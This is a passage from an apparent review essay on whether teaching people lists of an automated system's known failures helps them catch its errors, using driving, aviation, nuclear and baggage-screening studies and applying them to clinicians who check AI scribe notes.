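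| Scenario | Correct decision | Drivers who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control in heavy traffic | Switch off | 98% |
| Cruise control when the speed limit drops | Slow down | 92% |
| Cruise control on a sharp curve | Switch off and slow down | 73% |
| Lane keeping with faded lane lines | Switch off | 48% |
| Cruise control in a dark tunnel | Switch off | 43% |
| Lane keeping with no limit present | Leave on | 78% |
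| Combined system on a moderate motorway curve | Leave on | 58% |

The drivers did best when ordinary driving habits would have been enough. Drivers would slow down for heavy traffic or a lower speed limit anyway, and braking also switched off the cruise control. They did less well with faded lane lines and dark tunnels, which required them to remember something about the sensors, even though the training had covered lighting and the visibility of lane lines.

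The two lane-keeping scenarios give a rough estimate of how well the drivers could recognise a limit. If the 48% who switched the system off when the lines were faded are hits and the 22% who switched it off for no reason are false alarms, d′ is about 0.7. That is better than guessing, but poor for people who had watched a video on the subject within the previous hour or so.

The test probably made the drivers look worse than they were. The researchers had programmed the systems to keep working normally in every scenario, and a few participants said afterwards that they had left them on because nothing seemed wrong. A driver who does this while watching closely may be ready to intervene. The experiment also had no untrained group, so it can show how the lessons compare with one another but not whether any of them improved decisions.

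In a second experiment with another 60 drivers, Zhang and colleagues compared videos with training in a real car, and demonstrations with practice. Again, no type of training led to significantly better decisions about when to switch the system off. Training in the car may have helped most in situations close to those practised, while videos may have helped across a wider range. That difference would matter a good deal for unlisted failures, but the researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

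*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, by Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), gives more encouraging evidence about drivers who encounter a system's limits while using it. In two simulator studies, 45 people made five 25-minute drives through a city, a day or two apart. In the first study, the automation worked reliably. In the second, it sometimes reached a limit, prompted the driver to take over and switched off four seconds later. Both studies also included failures in which the system stayed on, gave no warning and did not respond properly to the traffic.

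Nkusi and colleagues conclude that encountering the announced limits kept drivers from trusting the car too much, sustained their monitoring and improved their interventions. If they are right, experience with one kind of problem helped drivers handle another, which did not happen among the engineering students in Berlin. But the drivers who encountered limits and those who didn't were in separate studies, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. Many responses to the silent failures were still dangerous, even though the car monitored the drivers' gaze and the experimenter reminded them of their responsibility before every drive.

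The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues told people about limits and then tested them on automation that kept working, whereas Nkusi and colleagues let people experience limits and then made the automation fail. Drivers may need to see a system fail before they act on what they know about its limits.

### Trust is a poor guide to reactions

In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues studied how drivers reacted when the cruise control failed, using 26 participants. The drivers' beliefs about how the system worked influenced their reactions, but their trust in it did not. Researchers often measure trust because questionnaires are easier to run than crash studies.

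Whether a lesson appears to work can also depend on what researchers measure. In the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, drivers who had learned about their own weaknesses kept a steadier position in the lane than the other groups, but they were no better at deciding when to switch the systems off, and all three groups trusted the systems about equally.

### Hazards on the list and hazards left off it

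DeGuzman's dissertation comes closer than any other driving research to the test needed for a failure catalogue. It compares a list of the system's limits with a lesson on the driver's responsibility, which uses two scenarios to show what happens when drivers stop paying attention. The responsibility lesson resembles a general warning but is more vivid than most.

*Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022) was the first study to compare the two approaches to training drivers on advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). In this online study, about 60 people watched one of the two videos and judged from dashcam clips whether they would take over. The groups did not differ in how well they distinguished clips that required a takeover from clips that did not. But immediately after training, the people who had learned the list were more inclined to take over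 in general, which signal detection theory calls a shift in criterion without a gain in sensitivity. This difference had disappeared several weeks later.

Two people in the list group said they would now feel freer to do other things in situations where the system should work. One explained that you "kind of rule out the situation in your head". Critics of failure catalogues fear this kind of reasoning, but the evidence here is two interviews about what people intended to do.

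A simulator experiment then measured drivers' behaviour. Forty drivers watched the list video, the responsibility video or neither, and all had a device that alerted them when they looked away from the road for too long. Each then met eight hazards while using adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. In four, another vehicle moved into the driver's lane, a limit both videos had mentioned. In the other four, traffic ahead braked, which neither video had covered. The automation could avoid a collision by itself in two hazards of each kind.

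Before any sign of a hazard appeared, drivers in the responsibility group looked at a side task for three seconds or longer 75% less often than untrained drivers and 65% less often than the list group. According to *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), the journal article on this experiment, the list brought no such benefits. DeGuzman and colleagues also found that drivers who had learned the list took over later than untrained drivers.

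The delay is a reason for concern about catalogues, but it isn't clear evidence that they narrow attention. Narrowing should make people respond faster to listed hazards and more slowly to unlisted ones, but this result covers all the hazards together. Drivers who thought they knew when the system would fail may have waited longer to take over. Later takeovers were not always worse, since half of the hazards required none. Drivers switched the automation off in about 86% of the hazards, so many of their interventions were unnecessary. The 16 collisions were too few for DeGuzman to analyse separately.

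Drivers in the responsibility group did improve more on the hazards that their video had mentioned. For instance, they spent more time looking at the early signs of a lane change. Even a lesson about general vigilance seems to work better for the hazards it uses as examples.

However, every participant, including the untrained ones, had completed a practice drive before the test in which a vehicle ahead braked suddenly, once too hard for the automation to cope. This was close to the hazard that the videos left out, so the practice may have hidden a loss that an entirely unfamiliar failure would have revealed. With only 13 or 14 people in each group, the experiment would also have missed a small loss.

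## Pilots trained on automation modes and known malfunctions

Drivers usually learn about their car's automation from a manual or a short video, whereas airline pilots take a course on each type of aircraft they fly and regularly practise failures in a simulator. If teaching people how automation goes wrong were enough for them to catch its errors, pilots should be good at catching them. Few experiments have tested such teaching directly, but a good deal of evidence shows what trained pilots know and notice, and how they respond to failures they have practised or read about.

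### One display, two descents

An autopilot's mode determines what the autopilot controls and what its target is. The same knob can do different things in different modes, so a pilot who is wrong about the active mode may give a sensible command and get a dangerous result.

This probably happened to an Airbus A320 flying to Strasbourg on 20 January 1992. Its pilots could set a descent as an angle in degrees or as a rate in feet per minute. The two modes shared a knob and a display window, and a push-button switched between them. The US Federal Aviation Administration explains in *Airbus A320-111* that an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", and that a nearby label gave the mode. The captain had planned a descent of 3.3 degrees, which at approach speed is about 800 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain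 about 45 seconds later. Eighty-seven of the 96 people on board died.

The French Commission of Investigation, whose report is on the FAA's website in English (2022), was almost certain that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode but could not prove why. In *Direct Causes of the Accident*, it called a misunderstanding about the mode, or a mistake in entering the number, "quite probable". The crew did not notice that they were descending four times too fast, with the nose abnormally low and the speed increasing. They were busy lining up with the runway, had skipped many of the required call-outs, and had no system to warn them that they were close to the ground.

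Other crews had already made the same mistake. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) describes two A320 approaches, at Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990, in which the pilots intended a three-degree descent but had the autopilot in vertical speed mode. Both crews recovered and later reported the error, so it could have gone into a failure catalogue before the crash. According to *Steps Taken and Additional Recommendations*, another part of the French report, the aviation authority told airlines about the risk only after the crash, and asked them to check their procedures, manuals and crews' knowledge.

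The display later changed too, so that a rate of 3,300 feet per minute now appears as "-3300". This helps every pilot, including those who would have forgotten a lesson about the two modes. In *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the commission treated both the cockpit's design and the crew's shortcomings as problems. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) likewise conclude in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among users as highly trained as pilots. If designers can remove a source of confusion, a catalogue of known failures should include it only until they do.

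The French report also points to a drawback of failure training that the driving and process-control experiments did not measure. The two pilots' A320 course had concentrated more on automatic approaches and failures than on "standard" approaches like the one they flew that night, and the commission noted deficiencies in how they flew it. One accident cannot show that the course was to blame, but practising failures does take time from other training. Clinicians who spend an onboarding session on an AI scribe's invented examinations may get less practice in reviewing ordinary notes.

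### Twelve pilots and the same mistake

Johnson and Pritchett recreated the Strasbourg error in a simulator with 12 airline pilots. None had flown an A320, so the researchers explained its modes and how they differed from those of the pilots' own aircraft. They did not mention that crews had confused the two descent modes. They also misled the pilots about the study's purpose, saying they wanted to know when pilots would take manual control after seeing the runway.

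On each approach, the pilot called out the settings and an experimenter acting as co-pilot entered them. The first three approaches were normal. On the fourth, the experimenter selected vertical speed instead of flight path angle, and the aircraft descended at 3,200 feet per minute instead of 3.2 degrees.

| When the pilot acted | Number of pilots |
|---|---|
| Almost at once, after noticing the steep nose-down attitude | 1 |
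| After losing about 1,500 feet | 1 |
| After losing about 2,800 feet, too late to avoid the ground at Strasbourg | 6 |
| Not before the simulated aircraft hit the ground | 4 |

Only two of the 12 pilots acted in time. The estimate is rough because the group was small, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of such pilots who would act in time is entirely below half.

All 12 pilots were confused and concerned about the increasing descent rate and speed. Some asked for speed brakes or a shallower angle, without noticing that the autopilot was not following an angle. Only one recognized that the autopilot was in the wrong mode. The other seven who acted took manual control because the descent was too steep, and meant to find out why later. They could respond without a diagnosis, but most waited too long.

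Johnson and Pritchett's test was harder than ordinary flying in some ways. The aircraft was unfamiliar, and the pilots looked mainly through a head-up display that did not show the mode. Someone else had pressed the wrong button, so the pilots had no memory of doing it. The result shows that explaining the modes is not enough under these conditions. It does not show whether a catalogue entry about the specific confusion would have worked better, because no group heard about that confusion.

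### Gaps in what trained pilots know

Airline pilots also have gaps in their knowledge of the modes of the automated aircraft they fly. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience with the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were about to finish training on the 737-300. The researchers built problems into the flight and asked the pilots questions during its quieter phases.

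Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Unusual situations were much harder. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen described a procedure that left the automatic throttle control on. At that speed, it would push the throttles forward again after the pilot pulled them back. Only three pilots could name all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode once the aircraft was following the landing signals, and seven could not describe any way that worked.

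Some of these pilots had knowledge that they did not use, which Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge. Three could describe afterwards how the automatic throttle behaves during takeoff, but had not applied this when planning to abandon a takeoff. Others were unaware of gaps in their knowledge, including one who said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The experienced pilots forgot to activate a mode less often and did much better on three of the other tasks, but the two groups differed little on the rest. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots rarely meet situations that would expose what they don't know, and can usually avoid modes they understand badly. This is an argument for teaching rare failures deliberately, since people may never learn about them through ordinary work. But pilots who can recite such a lesson may still fail to use it.

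Part of the problem is the number of conditions pilots have to learn. Sarter and Woods describe the 1990 crash of an A320 at Bangalore, in which the autopilot entered a mode that let the engines go to idle and ignored altitude limits. A pilot could activate this mode in at least three ways. The pilot at Bangalore apparently did so by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off near its previous target, without realising that this would change the mode. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact. A catalogue entry that described only the dangerous mode would have left out how the crew got into it.

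### Looking at the wrong mode and leaving it

The cockpit displays the active mode, but pilots often miss changes to it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), Boeing research found that pilots don't notice 30–40% of mode changes, even though a green box appears briefly around the new mode.

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design of an experiment by Randall Mumaw, Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens that tested whether pilots look at the display, and what they do when they see something wrong. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour flight in a 747-400 simulator. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and at certain points made the display show a false mode. After the flight, the pilots took a test of how well they understood the automation.

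In one part of the flight, the aircraft was cruising in a mode that would keep it from descending at the planned point. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the 20 pilots had the right mode in place by then. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the wrong mode and left it unchanged. Many were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

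These nine pilots resemble the Berlin students who opened the right readings without taking them in, and the drivers who watched the road and still crashed. But the pilots may instead have read the mode correctly without knowing what it would do. A lesson on the modes could help in that case, but not if they had looked at the label without registering it. Mumaw and Billman recommend testing pilots' knowledge as well, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

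A catalogue entry would help these nine only if it explained which mode is wrong in which situation and what the aircraft will do if the pilot leaves it on.

### Few tests of lessons on modes

In 2000, Boeing planned to teach pilots more about automation modes and check whether this improved their performance. Mumaw reported that pilots learned only the basics of the automation during training, were expected to pick up the rest at work, and had a weak understanding of where its "traps" lay. Boeing's proposed material explained why each mode existed, when to use it and how it could lead a pilot into a trap, so pilots would learn about failures as part of learning how the system worked.

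The later *Cognitive Engineering in Training* also found skills that pilots learn from experience but not from their courses, and used them to design lessons on monitoring the flight path. Showing that such lessons work is harder than designing them, and Potter, Blickensderfer and Boquet (2014), in *Training Monitoring Skills in Helicopter Pilots*, described research on monitoring training for pilots as "nearly nonexistent". The online course they studied taught helicopter crews general monitoring skills rather than the failures of a particular autopilot.

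Regulators have still encouraged training on automation modes. The ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, recommended teaching pilots about the mode displays because incident reports and flight data showed that they did not understand them well enough. It required airlines to collect data on whether their training worked. The FAA's *AC 120-123* (2022), its guidance on managing the flight path, includes an appendix of procedures for staying aware of the mode. Neither document shows whether learning about one mode confusion makes a pilot better or worse at catching another.

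### Practising a failure when you know it is coming

Airline pilots practise a standard set of emergencies so often that they know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested whether this practice works when pilots don't know what is coming. The researchers gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that appear in every round of recurrent training: an aerodynamic stall, wind shear near the ground, and an engine failure during takeoff. Each pilot faced the emergencies both as training normally presents them and in a less predictable way.

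In the familiar version, the pilots responded correctly and in similar ways. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely between pilots. The pilots had practised these listed failures many times, but they had less practice at recognising the emergency and choosing a response, because a pilot who begins a session knowing that an engine will fail only has to carry out the procedure.

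This matters for catalogues of known failures. Suppose an onboarding session shows overseers ten notes in a row in which an AI scribe recorded an examination that never happened. They will soon spot these errors easily because they know each note contains one. At work, they have to notice such an error among many correct notes while thinking about something else, so a test at the end of the session would probably overstate how much they had learned.

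*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman et al., 2018) tested whether less predictable practice solves the problem. Twenty pilots practised handling failures that made a largely unfamiliar simulated aircraft hard to control. Half practised the failures in a predictable, unvarying way, and the other half practised the same failures in a varied order and in changing circumstances. All then faced a surprise test in which they had to apply what they had learned to a new problem.

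The varied group took longer to identify the failures during practice, but understood the new problem better and handled it better. On two control tests, which checked for differences in how surprised the pilots were and how well they flew, the groups did not differ significantly. Training that looks less successful while it is going on can therefore prepare people better for what comes afterwards. With ten pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain. (Variety of examples seems to help people learn visual search too.)

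A later experiment at Delft in the Netherlands tested pilots separately on autopilot malfunctions they had practised and on new ones. Forty-five general aviation pilots trained for two hours on an autopilot in a simulator, with failures such as a blocked speed sensor or a broken actuator. One group of 15 heard in advance what would fail and what to do about it. Another group had to work out the problem with no help, and a third with two hints. All the groups learned the solution before trying each failure a second time.

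The test contained two failures from the training and four new ones. The group that had worked things out with hints correctly diagnosed 74% of the problems, compared with 51% for the group that had explored without help and 49% for the group that had heard the answers in advance. The advantage was similar for practised and new failures. The three groups scored about the same on a written test of knowledge.

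This is encouraging for people who want to teach known failures. Of the three groups, the one that was simply given the answers most resembles overseers who read a catalogue, and it did worse than the pilots who practised finding the faults. All the groups learned the same malfunctions, so the difference came from how they practised. The experiment had no group without failure training, so it cannot show whether any of the three handled new failures better or worse than untrained pilots would have. Every test flight also contained a failure, so there was no measure of false alarms. The pilots took the test right after training, when the lessons were freshest.

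Industry guidance has moved in a similar direction. The airline association IATA's *Flight Path Management Recommendations* (2026) defines evidence-based training as developing a pilot's overall competence instead of measuring performance on single events. It describes monitoring as comparing the actual state with the expected one, which requires a mental model of what should be happening. Evidence-based training relies on skills carrying over from practised events to unfamiliar ones. The Dutch experiments partly support that assumption, but they do not show that general competence makes lessons on particular malfunctions unnecessary.

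### The Boeing 737 MAX

In late 2018, every airline flying the Boeing 737 MAX received a description of a known malfunction. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training.

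On 29 October 2018, this malfunction brought down Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the next day the FAA ordered them to add its content to their flight manuals. The bulletin had most of the parts of a good entry. It described the behaviour (the stabiliser moving nose-down for up to 10 seconds at a time), the condition (a faulty sensor during manual flight) and signs including a stall warning on one side of the cockpit and disagreement between the airspeed readings. It told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes turning off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. It also warned that the movement could start again five seconds after a pilot countered it. The bulletin did not name MCAS, but Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later.

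Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had the listed failure on 10 March 2019. Soon after takeoff, the sensor on the captain's side gave a false reading and the stall warning began. The airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps and the autopilot disconnected, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots partly countered it with the electric switches. After MCAS activated again, they used the cutout switches, as instructed in the bulletin.

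The aircraft was still badly out of trim, and it was flying very fast because the engines had stayed at takeoff power. The pilots could not turn the manual wheel that moves the stabiliser when the motor is off. The flight data suggest they then switched the motor back on. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground about six minutes after takeoff. All 157 people on board died.

The crew had apparently recognised the failure well enough to take the main action against it, but they had not first removed the forces on the controls. The bulletin mentioned only in a note that pilots could do this with electric trim before using the cutout switches, and the crew were also dealing with a stall warning and unreliable airspeed, which have their own procedures. An accurate entry on a known failure can still be hard to use if the signs it lists also belong to other failures, or if the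 action it calls for gets harder the longer the overseer waits.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots in a 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. When assessing the risk of MCAS activating by mistake, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement and respond with the usual procedure. Its simulator tests reproduced that movement but not the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off. The crews of the two accident flights faced the movement and the alerts at once, and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Nor did the crew who had flown the Lion Air aircraft the day before its accident, although they eventually used the cutout switches and landed safely. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers take account of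 how all the alerts from a failure affect pilots. Indonesia's investigators also concluded that the assumptions about pilots had proved wrong.

An AI developer could make the same mistake when it tests a catalogue of known failures. Overseers who catch an invented examination in an otherwise correct note may still miss one when the note also has a wrong dose and a muddled history, the patient is asking questions, and another patient is waiting.

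Investigators disagreed about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. In their final report of December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS and its reliance on one sensor, and considered the training and information from Boeing inadequate. The NTSB agreed about the role of MCAS but objected that the report had not properly examined the crew's performance. It argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time. The French investigation agency, the BEA, thought that the crew's actions and poor coordination had played a part even before MCAS first activated. The Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor's failure to electrical faults, while the NTSB attributed it to a collision with an object, most likely a bird.

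The Lion Air crew who landed safely had no bulletin and the Ethiopian crew had one, but the flights also differed in speed, in who was in the cockpit and in how each crew handled the first minutes, so we can't use the accident to judge whether training on known failures works. We don't know how an untrained crew would have done on flight 302. The case does show that telling people about a failure, even with a prescribed response, is a weak substitute for removing it. Before the FAA let the aircraft fly again in 2020, it required simulator training for pilots and software that compares both sensors and activates only once for each event.

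### Procedures that do not depend on a diagnosis

Aviation has responded to unexpected failures by broadening what pilots practice. The nuclear industry instead changed its procedures, after an accident in which operators misdiagnosed the problem.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel suggested the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The valve was on top of a tank called the pressuriser, where the water level rose as water escaped through the valve. The operators therefore thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

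This failure was known as well. *The Need for Change* (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979) describes an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open there too, and the operators also reduced the emergency cooling because the pressuriser level was rising. The incident did no serious harm because the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged it to send operators clear instructions, but it didn't. A catalogue entry on this failure might well have helped the operators at Three Mile Island.

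Emergency procedures were event-based, meaning that each dealt with a particular accident, such as a broken pipe, and operators had to identify the accident before they could choose the procedure. If the diagnosis was wrong, they would follow the wrong steps. If the accident was not on the list that operators studied, or two things had failed at once, no procedure fitted. Regulators could have added the stuck valve to the list, but that would not have solved these problems.

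The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore required plants to rewrite their procedures. Its *Guidelines for the Preparation of Emergency Operating Procedures* (1982) called for symptom-based procedures, which let operators keep the plant safe by acting on the readings, without first diagnosing the event. The version for Westinghouse reactors has six safety functions that operators must protect: stopping the nuclear reaction, cooling the core, removing heat, keeping the reactor vessel intact, maintaining the containment building, and keeping enough water in the system. For each function, a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the readings leads to a colour. Red means that operators must leave their current procedure and restore that function at once, whatever the cause.

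At Three Mile Island, such a procedure would have directed the operators' attention to whether the core was getting enough cooling, without their needing to know about the valve. The method guards against unlisted failures because an accident that endangers the core has to disturb at least one of a few functions, however the plant breaks down. A list of functions can therefore cover far more accidents than a list of causes of the same length. The method still depends on accurate instruments and on someone having chosen the right functions.

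The method can delay the response, because a symptom appears only once a failure has begun to do damage. An operator who recognises a known accident early can go straight to the remedy. General procedures may also include steps that a particular accident doesn't need. Westinghouse plants have therefore kept procedures for particular accidents, such as a burst tube in a steam generator, and use the six functions as a check in case the diagnosis is wrong. This makes the procedures more complicated, because someone has to monitor the functions while the rest of the crew works on the diagnosed problem.

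Operators who use the method still need understanding. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, observed crews at two plants in 38 simulated emergencies. The crews had the new procedures, but in several cases these did not fully cover the situation, so the crews worked out for themselves what was happening and what to do next.

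Overseers of an AI system could combine the two kinds of procedure in the same way. A clinician who reviews an AI scribe's notes might learn that it invents examinations after phone calls, and also check every drug, dose and diagnosis against what was said. This check would catch a wrong dose even if no catalogue of errors had predicted it. It would take more work than in a reactor control room, where instruments show when the cooling is failing, because a wrong dose in a fluent note looks just like a correct one.

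## Baggage screeners and document inspectors trained on known targets

Airport baggage screeners learn what to look for, much like a supervisor studying a list of an AI system's known failures. According to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, screeners memorize images of threats during training and compare the objects in a bag with those images. They may miss an object that resembles none of them. Researchers can test this more easily in baggage screening than in driving or flying, because they can hide any object in an X-ray image and show each volunteer hundreds of images. Several experiments have compared how well people detect trained and new targets in X-ray images, and others have made the same comparison with people who inspect software documents for faults.

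Practice normally makes the practised targets easier to find. It may not make new targets any easier to find, or it may even make them harder to find, which is the loss that critics of catalogues predict. To detect that loss, researchers have to compare people's results after training with their results before it, or with those of untrained people.

### Four familiar knives and four new ones

In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, 2004), 16 young volunteers searched X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives. In each of five sessions, they judged 300 bags, 60 of which contained a knife, and learned after each one whether they were right. The same four knives appeared in the first four sessions and were replaced by four new ones in the fifth, which the volunteers knew would look different. An eye tracker recorded where the volunteers looked.

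| Result | First session | Fourth session | Fifth session (new knives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives found | 71% | 80% | 76% |
| Safe bags stopped | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Knives the volunteers looked at | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Knives found after looking at them | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Eye movements before first looking at the knife | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Time to clear a safe bag | 3.9 s | 2.1 s | 2.5 s |

After practice, the volunteers looked at the knife sooner, but they were no more likely to look at it at all. They found more knives because they recognised more of the ones they looked at. They did not stop more safe bags, so they had become better at telling knives from other objects, not just more suspicious.

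Practice with examples might help overseers who look in the right place and still miss the error, as some of the Berlin students did with their readings. Instructions about where to look would not help them much.

Recognition got worse when the new knives appeared, but the volunteers kept about 5 of the 9 percentage points they had gained since the first session, so the training partly transferred.

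But by the fifth session the volunteers had also seen 1,200 images of bags, so some of the remaining gain may have come from getting used to X-rays. People who had practised for as long with many different knives might have found more than 76% of the new ones. The experiment had no such group, so its results can't rule out that four sessions with the same knives made the volunteers somewhat worse at finding new ones and that general practice concealed this. The test was also fairly mild, since the new targets were still knives.

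Smith and colleagues (2005) reported a similar pattern. Their participants searched for members of a category, either patterns of dots or objects in luggage, and did much worse when new members of the category replaced the familiar ones. They recovered with practice, then got worse again when a second new set appeared. *Preparing for Novelty with Diverse Training* (Brunstein and Gonzalez, 2010) notes that performance on new targets was still 6–14% better than in the first block of the experiment. The participants seem to have relied on recognising particular examples and made little use of what the examples had in common.

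### Search templates

Psychologists use the term "search template" for the mental picture of a target that people hold while looking for it. A good template distinguishes the target from everything else while allowing for differences between examples. A template that matches a single picture too closely will rule out other objects well, but it can also rule out other examples of the target.

An experiment using pictures of tropical fish shows how narrow a template can be. People learned the names of five species from one picture of each. They then searched for fish in pictures of coral reefs, with a species name shown before each search. The name helped when the reef contained the same fish picture they had learned, but not when it contained a different picture of that species, even though fish of one species look much alike.

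A second experiment tested whether mixing the examples would produce a broader template. Thirty-six people practised with the same 16 pictures, four from each of four species. Half searched for one picture throughout each block of practice, while the other half searched for all four pictures of a species in the same block. A day or two later, everyone briefly saw a familiar fish before each search. When the reef contained a new fish of that species, this hint sped up the people who had practised with mixed pictures, but not those who had practised with one picture at a time.

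Both groups had seen the same pictures equally often, so the order of practice made the difference. An employer who wants overseers to recognise invented physical examinations in general should therefore probably mix different examples in each exercise. Repeating a single striking example until everyone knows it could teach them to recognise little beyond that example.

### Several kinds of target and a few examples of each

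Training can also vary the kinds of target. Gonzalez and Madhavan (2010), in *Diversity during training enhances detection of novel stimuli*, assigned 36 students to three groups. One group practised on 400 bags with targets from a single category, such as knives or guns, another practised on 400 bags with targets from five categories, and the third had no practice. The next day, all of them searched 100 bags for dangerous objects that belonged to none of the five categories. They hadn't been shown these objects beforehand and had to judge for themselves what was dangerous.

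| Training | Targets found in practice | New targets found | False alarms in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 85% | 35% | 28% |
| Five categories | 72% | 69% | 11% |
| None | – | 30% | 20% |

The students who practised on one category did best during training, but on the new objects they did hardly better than untrained students (35% versus 30%). Neither that difference nor the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. The students who practised on five categories found about twice as many new objects as either of the other groups, with fewer false alarms. As with the pilots, varied practice led to worse results during training but prepared people better.

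For the one-category group, this is a gain on known targets with no transfer to new ones. It isn't a measurable loss, although the experiment could have missed one. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect on new targets that runs from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of about 18. Also, these students had spent an hour searching the same kind of bags, which ought to have given them some advantage over people who had never done the task. Perhaps such practice is useless for finding unfamiliar objects, or perhaps it helped and a narrower idea of what to look for cancelled the benefit. (Some of the paper's statistics also don't match its count of 36 participants, so the exact significance levels are doubtful.)

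Training on more examples is not always better. Brunstein and Gonzalez trained 72 students on knives only, on tools only, or on four categories that did not include tools. Within each group, half the students practised on five objects and the other half on 20. All the students then searched for five tools they had not seen before.

| Objects in training | d′ on new tools after 5 objects | d′ on new tools after 20 objects |
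|---|---|---|
| Knives | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Other tools | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Knives, guns, scissors and glass objects | 1.98 | 0.83 |

Variety across categories again helped. Students who had practised on four other categories recognised new tools better than students who had practised on tools. But in every group, students who had practised on 20 objects did worse than those who had practised on five. The students with 20 objects got a different set of five in each quarter of the training, so they had much less practice with each object. They also did worse during the training, so they may not have learned the objects well enough to generalise from them.

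This suggests that a catalogue should cover several kinds of failure, with a few well-practised examples of each. But the experiment had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether practising on knives alone made anyone worse at finding tools. The benefits of variety are probably limited too. Brunstein and Gonzalez describe experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which frequent searches for some kinds of tool helped people find rarer kinds, but searches for an unrelated category did not. Both studies of varied training used novices and put targets in half of the bags, far more than a screener would encounter.

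Airports give screeners more practice on the job. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a system that inserts pictures of threats into the X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners how they did. An employer could similarly add known errors to some AI drafts, provided that someone removes them before the drafts are used. This would remind overseers of rare failures they might otherwise forget. But repeatedly adding the same kind of error could produce the same narrow skill as training on a single category.

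### Learning what belongs in the bag

People can also learn to recognise the objects that belong in a bag. Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, had 60 novices sort X-rays of single objects into categories. A third sorted only threats, a third sorted only safe objects, and the rest sorted half of each. They then judged 168 bags, half of which contained a threat that nobody had seen in training.

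| Objects sorted in training | Threats found | Safe bags flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 74% | 38% | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| Safe objects | 62% | 15% | 1.46 | 0.42 |
| Both | 70% | 19% | 1.45 | 0.19 |

The people who had studied only threats found the most threats, but they also flagged 38% of the safe bags, even though the researchers had told them to treat unfamiliar objects as safe. The people who had studied both threats and safe objects found nearly as many threats and flagged half as many safe bags. If 100 of every 1,000 bags contained a threat, and the rates stayed the same, screeners trained on threats alone would catch 74 threats and stop 342 safe bags, while screeners trained on both would catch 70 and stop 171.

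A failure catalogue contains only errors, so it resembles the training on threats alone. Adding correct outputs might reduce false alarms, especially where the sign of a failure also occurs in correct work, as "thank you" does in transcripts. It might also help overseers catch unlisted failures, since someone who knows what a good note looks like can notice that something is wrong without knowing the specific error.

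The evidence for that second benefit is weaker. The threats in the test were new objects, but they came from the same 14 categories that the threat-trained group had studied, and this experiment had no untrained group. In a later experiment, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues compared an enhanced version of their training with practice alone. In bags without extra overlap between objects, the trained group found 81% of the threats and the practice group found 74%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. In bags with more overlap, the trained group found 44% and the practice group 41%.

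### The gorilla in the lung scan

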